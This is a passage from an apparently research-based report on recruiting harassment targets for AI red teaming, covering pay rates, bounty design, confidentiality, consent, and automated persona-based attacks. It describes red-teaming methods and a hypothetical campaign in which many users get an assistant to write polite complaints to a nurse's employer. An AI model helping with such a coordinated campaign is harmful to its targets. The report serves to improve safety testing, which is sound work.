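The first option probably preserves the most knowledge for the least exposure, since a target's understanding of campaigns seems most useful in choosing what to test. Some risk remains because she has to remember what happened in order to write it down. The fifth option has a little support from practice. A red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that ready-made prompts were reassuring because "I didn't come up with this". But a target who only runs other people's prompts gets no chance to use the experience she was invited for.

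A harassment target could advise another tester, suggesting follow-up questions after hearing a short description of each reply. This would preserve much of the back-and-forth that Korean participants found valuable. But the tester would still have to read the abuse, and if the tester is a contractor without health benefits, the organisers have protected the target by passing the risk to someone with less power to refuse it.

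## How should participants be paid, and who controls what they contribute?

Pay for red teaming varies widely. Participants in the Korean study by Kim and colleagues earned $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or $15.20 to $19 an hour. Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI labs, has advertised red teaming at $70 to $84 an hour. Some testers compete for a prize, and others are unpaid.

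### Rates for testers and advisers

Public red-teaming events often rely on volunteers. Gillespie and colleagues write that over 2,000 took part at DEF CON in 2023, and that AI companies have also rewarded outside experts with reputation, job leads or free use of a model instead of money. Unpaid work attracts people who have time to spare. These rewards may suit a student who wants a career in AI security, but they are nearly worthless to a harassment target who can't safely tell anyone she took part.

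Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind paid participants for 3,236 hours of work, 1,614 attacking the chatbot and 1,622 judging the results, at or above the living wage where each person lived. They don't give the hourly rate. If it averaged $20, the exercise cost about $65,000 in pay. At $77, the middle of Mercor's range, it would have cost about $249,000, so a company that wants hundreds of testers has a reason to avoid specialist rates.

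Organisers use other incentives besides money. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them with human testers. The incentives ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

Job advertisements are easier to compare because they give hourly rates. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, a listing for independent contractors, offered $70 to $84 an hour. Another Mercor listing, *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026), offered $50 to $111. Trajectory Labs offered $50 to $80 an hour for a two-month contract in late 2025.

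The clearest published rates for lived-experience advisers come from Australian organisations that consult people about public services. The Victorian Government's *Template 3* (2025) sets A$64 an hour for workshops, storytelling and advisory work. The state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing gives wider ranges that depend on the skills required. AHURI (2025), a housing research institute, pays speakers more than advisers, and the Queensland Mental Health Commission has a low starting rate for activities such as attending a forum. The table converts these rates at 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, roughly the 2025 exchange rate.

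| Payer | Work | Published rate | US dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Red teaming, questionnaires and interview | $38 per session | $15–19 |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Attacking or judging | Local living wage or more | Not published |
| Queensland Mental Health Commission | Basic participation | A$25 an hour | $16 |
| AHURI | Advising | A$40 an hour | $26 |
| AHURI | Speaking | A$100 an hour | $65 |
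| Department of Families, Fairness and Housing | General consultation | A$35–60 an hour | $23–39 |
| Department of Families, Fairness and Housing | Skilled consultation | A$50–100 an hour | $33–65 |
| Victorian Government | Lived-experience advice | A$64 an hour | $42 |
| Trajectory Labs | Specialist red teaming | $50–80 an hour | $50–80 |
| Mercor | Specialist red teaming | $50–111 an hour | $50–111 |
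| Mercor | Specialist red teaming | $70–84 an hour | $70–84 |

Mercor's safety listing (last row) offers roughly 3.7 to 5.5 times what the Korean participants earned. Part of the gap is easy to defend because wages differ between countries and a contractor's pay has to cover the weeks between projects. The Korean payment also covered a rest break and an interview, which are easier than attacking a chatbot.

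The qualifications are harder to defend if a company wants expertise in harassment. Mercor's safety listing requires a degree and at least five years' professional experience in a field such as trust and safety, cybersecurity or investigative journalism. A reporter who had been through a harassment campaign could qualify through their reporting, but the experience of being harassed would not count towards the requirement.

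An hourly rate also depends on which hours the organiser counts. If a target earns $42 an hour for a three-hour workshop, then spends two unpaid hours finding old screenshots and another on a follow-up call, she actually earns $21 an hour. The Victorian template suggests that organisers consider paying people to review documents and attend a debrief, which would close much of that gap. Applicants do unpaid work too. All 117 people who answered the Korean advertisement had to describe painful experiences in the screening survey, but Kim and colleagues report paying only the 20 they selected.

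### What each kind of payment encourages

A bounty pays someone for finding a failure, which gives them a reason to look hard for one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues that contractors and bounty hunters need good reasons to try their hardest, because otherwise a company may conclude that its safeguards are strong when the testers were just unmotivated. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended trial bounties for bias and safety problems, with payments that reflect severity, but warned against creating perverse incentives.

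Paying testers for each failure they find can discourage them from looking for harms that take longer to uncover. If a company pays $5 per failure, a tester who gets an insult out of a chatbot every five minutes earns $60 an hour. Another tester, who spends two hours working out how forty users could each ask the chatbot for one polite complaint about the same person, earns $2.50 an hour, or nothing if the company doesn't count her finding as a failure. Weidinger and colleagues note that rewards for easily identified harms can make testers cluster around the same weaknesses.

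Paying more for severe failures would help with that problem, but it could push targets towards the most distressing attacks. The Korean results give some idea of the incentive. Participants rated all nine attempts as successful when they pressed a chatbot to become more aggressive, compared with 7 of 16 when they presented the request as a neutral report on what society thinks. At $5 per success, the aggressive approach would have earned an average of $5 per attempt and the neutral one about $2.19. The samples are small, and participants may have pressed harder only when a conversation was already going their way. Everyone also got the same $38, so participants had no financial reason to choose either approach.

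Companies can write bounty rules that discourage trivial findings. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's refusals). OpenAI lists rude language as an example of a result that doesn't qualify, but it may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. The nurse in the earlier example could argue that 200 polite letters to her hospital meet that standard. However, she may not be a user of the product, and she couldn't easily demonstrate the flaw without a large number of accounts.

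OpenAI's bounties for biological risks pay far more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that defeated all five of its safety questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for such a jailbreak to $50,000. In both versions, OpenAI can choose to give smaller awards for partial success. If 100 people each spent 40 hours on the original challenge and one of them won, the average pay would be $6.25 an hour, and the other 99 would probably get little or nothing. Those odds might be acceptable to a security researcher with a salary, but in a similar contest on harassment risks, targets would have to relive the abuse they faced for a small chance of any pay.

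Hourly pay removes the reason to chase easy or upsetting failures. Weidinger and colleagues chose it so that participants had no incentive to rush. But it gives someone who needs the money a reason to stay when she would rather leave. A fixed fee, paid in full even to those who stop early, avoids both problems, and the Korean study used this arrangement. A company could still offer bounties to professional attackers while paying targets for the time they spend choosing scenarios and judging answers.

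For longer work, a consultancy fee makes more sense. Survivor Alliance's *Fundamentals for Compensation & Expenses* (2022) distinguishes a consultant, who supplies skills and knowledge that an organisation lacks, from someone who receives an honorarium, which is a gift to thank them for their time. A target who tells a company how its assistant could help a hostile forum is a consultant by this definition, but organisations can easily treat her contribution as a favour and offer her a gift card in recognition.

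NPC's *FAQ*, a British guide to paying people for lived experience, says there is no accepted benchmark and suggests several approaches, including paying what a freelancer would get. It also stresses telling people in financial hardship the exact date their money will arrive. A company that pays its contractors weekly should be able to do this easily.

### Could payment pressure people into taking part?

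A woman who has lost work because of a harassment campaign may badly need money, so a large fee could persuade her to do something she would otherwise refuse. This is a good reason to be careful about offering one. A large fee could also undermine screening for trauma, because some people would hide their symptoms for $500, though few would for $38.

Not paying participants doesn't solve the problem of financial pressure, though. Targets with savings could still volunteer, while poorer ones would either stay away or do the same distressing work for free. Kim and colleagues argue that payment should recognise participants' emotional labour and lived expertise. Paying people in full even if they stop early would still leave some with a financial reason to start.

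How an organiser sets rates for different tasks may matter more than whether it pays at all. The Victorian department lets people negotiate higher pay if a job involves a lot of emotional stress. In another Mercor listing, pay depends partly on how sensitive the work is. Paying more for harder work seems fair, but it also makes the tasks most likely to hurt someone the best paid. If writing abuse cases pays $40 an hour and attacking the model pays $80, a target who needs money will probably choose to attack the model.

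Organisers could instead pay one good rate for every job and offer applicants who fail the screening a less distressing job at that rate. A target would then lose no pay by choosing the safer work or by answering the trauma questionnaire honestly. She might still accept an offer because she can't pay her rent, and no payment scheme can fix that. Having a few days to decide before signing would at least give her time to ask someone else's opinion. No study seems to have tested how the size of the fee affects who joins a red team.

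### Who controls the story afterwards?

OpenAI's biology bounty puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. That is easy to justify when a leak could help someone make a biological weapon. The same wording would be bad for a harassment target, because her own account of the campaign might count as a communication with the company, and she could then need permission to share it.

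A better contract would keep only the working attack confidential, and only until the company had fixed it. The target would remain free to describe what happened to her, to speak to a therapist, lawyer or the police, and to say whether the company acted on her advice. Pendse and colleagues compared similar occupations and found that a lack of open discussion made it harder to keep such work safe over time. AI companies already let some professional evaluators publish their findings with limited redactions, so they would have to justify giving targets fewer rights.

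The DeepMind researchers promised that nothing participants said would be attributed to them. This protects participants from embarrassment and retaliation, but it also stops them from claiming the work as their own. Targets should be able to choose whether to be credited under their real name, under a pseudonym, or not at all. Withholding a real name is the more cautious choice and the easier one to change, because a published name can't be made secret again.

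Privacy can also conflict with the right to withdraw. The Korean researchers removed identifying details from the data as soon as they collected it. Once researchers can't tell which record belongs to a particular woman, they can't delete it for her. Organisers could give each participant a random code that identifies her record without revealing her name. They should also tell her when she will no longer be able to withdraw fully. A company can delete her written account and the test cases based on it, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from them.

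Some targets will want a company to train its model on their contributions, because they hope it will learn to recognise harassment. Others will agree only to their use in testing. The consent form should therefore ask separately about testing, training, sharing with other companies and publication. The DeepMind researchers told their participants that the conversations were for research settings only, which at least set a clear limit. Mercor faces a dispute over this sort of question. Law in Action reports that a class action filed in April 2026 accuses the company of training AI models on recorded interviews with job candidates and of giving clients data collected by monitoring contractors' computers. A court would still have to decide whether the accusations are true.

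Information about who took part can be as dangerous as the story. HR Dive reports that Mercor contractors began suing on 1 April over an alleged data breach in March. By late April there were at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary. The summary lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed information. Most contractors would worry about fraud after such a leak, but a harassment target would also worry that people on a forum knew what she looked like or what she was working on.

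As a precaution, the AI company could collect less personal information by having a survivors' organisation recruit and pay the participants, so that the company never learned their names. The organisation would then hold a list that harassers might want, and the company should pay to protect it. Participants who depend on the company for their next invitation may also soften their criticism, so a fixed-term contract is safer than a series of one-off sessions that the company can stop offering.

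### What survivor advocates ask for

Luminate's *Advocacy by survivors of online harms* (2024) is probably the closest study of how institutions treat people in this position. Luminate, a philanthropic funder, commissioned the researcher Nisha Varia to do it in 2023. She interviewed ten people, a mix of activists and Luminate's regional staff. They spoke mainly as people who work with survivors, and about campaigning rather than AI testing, but several of their complaints would apply easily to a red team.

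An American advocate who works with bereaved parents described organisations that brought parents in for an emotional appeal and then didn't contact them for months. For one event, a partner organisation planned to have ten people stand for hours around a desk in a hotel room, telling traumatic stories to a computer screen. Other organisations urged parents to lobby for a bill by telling them it was close to passing. When it failed, some parents were depressed for months. Red-team organisers who promise targets that their work will make AI safe could cause similar disappointment.

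A British advocate complained that companies sometimes write a proposal first and then invite people to be "consulted" on it. The advocate preferred trust and safety councils, whose members can meet regularly, get paid and check whether the company has followed their recommendations. The advocate also said that people with lived experience shouldn't have to keep retelling their trauma for others to treat them as experts.

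Such a council needn't be expensive. The Victorian template sets a fee of A$254 for a meeting of up to four hours, so eight advisers who met four times a year would cost A$8,128 (about $5,300), roughly a tenth of OpenAI's top reward for a biological jailbreak. Travel and psychological support would cost extra. Luminate recommends that funders include trauma support in any grant. A Nigerian advocate looked for organisations that offered legal or psychological support to women affected by online harms and found none, so a company that recruited targets where she works couldn't rely on referring them to a local charity.

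Later guidance, such as the Victorian template from November 2025, is more precise about money. The template covers travel, accommodation and meals as well as fees, but it wasn't written for AI testing and has no rules on confidentiality or the reuse of participants' stories. An organiser would have to combine it with a data agreement.

Even a well-paid council wouldn't represent every target. The American advocate said that white parents consistently got more attention and opportunities from some campaigners than parents of colour did. Survivors' groups also disagree about encryption, and some want more parental control while others put young people's privacy first. If a council's members disagree about whether an assistant should compare different users' requests to detect a harassment campaign, the company should publish both views along with its decision.

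## Could experts, advocates or automated testers do this instead?

A company could avoid much of this cost and risk by asking somebody other than a target. Advocates see many people's cases and can discuss them without reliving one of their own. Automated testers can try thousands of prompts without anyone having to type the abuse.

### Two researchers and 114 survivors

The best evidence on professional judgement comes from a related problem, technology-facilitated abuse, in which a partner or former partner uses phones, accounts and other technology to watch, harass or control someone. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots answer questions about this abuse. The user is normally the target, not the attacker, as in Our Wave's planned benchmark.

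The team, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora. Many were in survivors' own words. The researchers wrote others by turning a documented kind of abuse, such as installing spyware, into a question a survivor might ask. Of the 193 questions they chose, 54 seemed to come from would-be abusers, and they analysed those separately.

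They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots made for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers then judged 268 answers against guidance from support organisations and other sources. None of the paper's authors had experienced partner abuse, though two had trained in advocacy and work with survivors.

The judges found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. About 60% left out critical safety warnings, and the share rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. These models are old, so the failure rates matter less than what each kind of judge noticed.

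The researchers caught errors that few survivors could have caught. In ten cases, chatbots listed static on calls, odd texts or pop-ups as signs of spyware, which contradicts the team's experience in support clinics. The chatbots also failed to mention that some spyware can survive a factory reset. The most common safety fault was failing to warn people not to alert the abuser before collecting evidence.

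Prakash and colleagues then asked survivors whether they could act on the advice. They screened 1,133 people with open questions about bad experiences with technology, and 114 survivors completed the survey. This came closer to recruiting harassment targets than the DeepMind or Korean researchers did, because it selected people who had been abused. But their abusers were partners, not participants in a coordinated campaign, and the survivors rated advice without attacking a model.

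Survivors were most confident about following the answers from Aimee, the chatbot whose answers the researchers had most often rated unsafe, so a company that asked only survivors might have chosen the most dangerous of the four chatbots. Survivors also rated the answers that the researchers considered perfect no higher than the flawed ones, though the comparison included only 22 perfect answers. They also agreed poorly with each other.

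The survivors were answering a different question, so their ratings don't show that they were bad judges. They rated how confident they felt and how hard the advice would be to follow, and in their comments they described obstacles that a safety rating would not capture. One pointed out that getting her own phone plan would be difficult while her spouse paid the bills, and might start an argument about why she wanted it. Others found the answers too long to take in under stress.

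Fear of escalation came up 72 times in these comments. The researchers had already identified this danger, which is good evidence that professionals can learn what survivors fear without having lived through it.

A company could also learn from what targets have already written, without recruiting any. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) drew 2,797 questions from ten years of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. Computing and social-work researchers designed the scoring together. In the sample they checked by hand, 19.6% of chatbot answers contained damaging guidance, compared with 13.3% of Reddit threads. The earlier study's chatbot figure was higher, but its judges also counted missing warnings as unsafe, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots improved.

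Using old posts is cheap and doesn't require anyone to relive harassment for the company. But the people who wrote them didn't agree to help test AI, and a red team can't ask them what happened next.

### What 24 experts couldn't agree on

Advocates' priorities depend partly on whom they help. For *There's so much responsibility on users right now* (2023), researchers at Google interviewed 24 experts on online hate and harassment, who had 237 years of combined experience. The experts ranked the seven attack types in Thomas and colleagues' scheme, then sorted 45 pieces of safety advice by priority. The researchers asked them to think of general internet users rather than people already under attack.

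Eight experts ranked toxic content first, seven content leakage, five surveillance, three lockout and control, and one impersonation. Much of the disagreement came from different views of what a ranking should measure. Ten mainly considered how severe the harm could be, nine how common it was, and three how much a user could do about it. Some experts who worked with survivors of partner abuse ranked lockout and impersonation higher than their colleagues, while those who worked with journalists or content creators tended to rank toxic content higher.

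They agreed much more about routine security. Almost all (96%) gave high priority to two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They were divided on the advice never to send intimate images, which 38% rated a high priority, another 38% rated medium or low, and 25% wouldn't give at all. Some thought this advice was obviously effective, while others thought it blamed the victim.

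No expert ranked overloading first, and only three put it in their top three, though it includes pile-ons. The existing advice on overloading covered only network security, such as hiding your internet address, which doesn't stop a thousand hostile replies. The experts' reasoning was sound for general users, most of whom will never face a pile-on, but a red team that used this ranking would test for harassment campaigns last, if at all.

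So a company shouldn't treat one advocate as a substitute for all targets. It would do better to consult several who work with different people, and to tell them whether to rank by severity or by frequency. Experts with decades of professional experience also disagree with each other, which is a reason not to dismiss targets for disagreeing.

### Attacks written from a persona

The main argument for automation is scale. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out that manual red teaming is slow, needs skilled people and can miss some kinds of attack. Automated testers could also play all 200 people who complained about the nurse, which would be hard to arrange with volunteers.

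Most automated methods vary the type of harm and the style of attack but not the attacker. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) adds a persona, a short description of a person's age, job, background and sometimes motive. A language model rewrites an ordinary test prompt as that person might have put it, the tested model answers, and another model judges whether the answer is unsafe.

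The developer can choose a persona or let the system invent one. If the system invents it, a model writes a new persona for each prompt and scores its fit to the task from 0 to 1. The new persona replaces the current one if it scores at least as high.

The researchers started from up to 150 prompts and tested the method on six models, all now old. They compared it with an existing automated method that doesn't use personas. The variety score in the table is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

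| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Expert attackers invented by the model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Everyday users invented by the model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas clearly helped, and the invented ones raised both scores. Fixed everyday personas didn't improve the success rate. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks more effective, while details of daily life make them more varied. But varied wording doesn't guarantee varied harms, since a hundred differently worded prompts could all be attempts to elicit the same insult.

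The team also built a version for people to use and tried it with 11 practitioners who evaluate or red team AI at work. Participants wrote personas, then read and edited the attack prompts the model produced from them. Every participant found some of the prompts surprising, even though they had written the personas. Some held back when the persona was themselves but pushed further when it was a fictional character.

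A harassment target may need to do more than write the persona and leave the attacks to the model. Participants who edited the model's prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The useful human work seems to have been in the editing, which would require the target to read the abuse. With only 11 participants, this is weak evidence, and success may have encouraged people to keep editing. Everyone also used the persona tool last, after practising with other methods, so the study can't show that personas made people better attackers.

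### Does a persona know anything?

A persona supplies only a description, and the model generates the rest from its training data. That data may include Shafiqah Hudson's interviews, research on Kiwi Farms and thousands of posts by harassers, so the model could draw on more information about harassment campaigns in general than most people who have been through one. It can also recombine this material into an attack that nobody on the team had considered.

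But a persona can't supply facts that nobody wrote down. A model asked to imagine a harassed nurse might well infer that a hospital has to investigate every complaint, but it would have no way to infer that a particular nurse's hospital suspended her after the sixth. If that nurse added the detail to the persona, the knowledge would come from her, and the model would help spread it across more tests.

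The evidence is better on whether models can stand in for members of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imagining how a member would answer, then checked which set the models' answers resembled.

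For several groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to its members' own answers. When the models were asked what life was like in America for a person with impaired vision, this difference was significant in 18 of 24 comparisons, and for a non-binary person in 16 of 24. One model, answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. For nearly every group and model, the models' answers also varied less than people's did.

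Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. Writers seldom state their identity, so a passage that mentions blind people may well be by a sighted person. They expected the problem to persist in later models than those they tested in 2023, but made no such claim about models trained in other ways, for instance on text labelled with its author's identity. Later work has found similar problems. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that they were more prone to flattened portrayals when simulating members of marginalised groups. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a study in Bangladesh, found that human responses scored higher than the models' in every category of persona. One practitioner who used PersonaTeaming also remarked that most of the prompts sounded like "outgroup" members describing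 a group.

None of this work tested simulated harassment targets, and today's models may do better. A persona can also sound consistent without being accurate. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which simulated students with ADHD, warns that consistency may make a stereotype seem more credible than it is.

However, Wang and colleagues found no such distortion when models judged whether messages were toxic, and they consider simulated raters acceptable for some labelling work. They also accept that simulation may be justified where real participants would face distressing content, as they would here. When they wanted a wide range of ideas, including possible harms from an invented app, random personas with details such as pets and favourite meals generally produced more variety than personas based on race or gender. A team that wants a broad first list of abuse cases could therefore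 use random personas instead of imitating marginalised people.

Somebody still has to tell an automated tester what to look for. Feffer and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying only the written instructions and the model under attack. They adapted the instructions from five real exercises, including the Korean study. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions also did better when they included examples and worse when they defined the harm. Five sets of instructions are too few to be sure which feature made the difference, but Feffer and colleagues also conclude that which risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that seems right. If nobody mentions polite complaints to a target's employer, an automated tester looking for psychological harm will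 probably focus on insults.

Practitioners have also been cautious about automated tools. Of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the ones available. The interviews were published in 2025, and the tools have changed since.

### Objections to relying on targets

One real case is enough to show that an assistant can help a crowd get someone suspended, and automated tests can then measure how often the attack works. A target can therefore help a red team even if she knows only one campaign and that campaign was unusual. Her limited experience is more of a problem when a team decides what to test first, because she may give priority to whatever happened to her.

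Recruiting several targets instead of one makes it much more likely that someone has seen a given tactic. Suppose one harassment campaign in five involves complaints to the target's employer. A single target has a 20% chance of having seen this tactic. If the campaigns are unrelated, the chance that at least one target has seen it rises to 67% with five targets and 89% with ten. An advocate with 50 varied cases would almost certainly know it, which is probably the strongest argument for using advocates. But their cases usually aren't that varied. An advocate might learn very little about a hostile forum from 50 clients with abusive former partners.

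Belonging to a group doesn't make someone an expert, and insiders in the DeepMind exercise had no significant advantage as attackers. This is a good objection to recruiting by identity alone, but a much weaker one to recruiting people for what they have been through. Experience doesn't guarantee understanding either, as the survivors' confidence in Aimee suggests. Organisers could ask applicants to explain how the harassment campaign against them spread and what slowed it down, then choose those who explain it well. That would favour articulate people, so organisers should let applicants answer aloud or in writing.

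Targets' knowledge of tactics goes out of date, but so does the knowledge of professionals and of models that can't look things up. In the summer of 2022, the experts in the Google study saw account verification as something platforms reserved for celebrities and similar users. By the end of that year, Twitter was selling it. The best response is to ask targets about what changes slowly, such as what the harassers wanted and why reporting them failed, and to learn about current tactics from people who handle new cases every week. Targets who are still being harassed would know the newest tactics, but they also have the most to lose by taking part.

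### Who could do which job

In the table, "evidence" means a study has examined something close to the job, whether or not the result was favourable. "Argument" means the entry rests on reasoning or individual cases.

| Source of knowledge | Choosing what to test | Attacking | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of coordinated harassment | **Argument:** they know how a campaign develops and what failed to stop it | **Argument:** their memories could suggest follow-up questions | **Argument:** they may see the harm in polite messages; people who had been targets of any toxic content judged comments more harshly |
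| Members of a group that faces prejudice | **Argument:** they can spot impostors and coded language | **Evidence:** no clear advantage over outsiders | **Evidence:** they object to different things from outsiders |
| Survivors of technology-enabled partner abuse | **Evidence:** questions based on their experiences exposed many bad answers | **Argument:** they know what an abuser might ask for | **Evidence:** they explain why advice is hard to follow, but their ratings agree poorly |
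| Advocates and specialist researchers | **Evidence:** they know many threats but rank them differently | **Argument:** their cases could suggest attacks | **Evidence:** they catch technical errors and missing warnings |
| Automated testers | **Evidence:** the results depend on instructions that people write | **Evidence:** they work at scale, and expert personas raise the success rate | **Evidence:** one AI judge underrated the severity of harassment |
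| Simulated members of a group | **Evidence:** they can sound like outsiders; random personas give more varied ideas | **Argument:** they might suggest new wording, but could repeat stereotypes | **Evidence:** little distortion when labelling toxic messages, in tests of older models |
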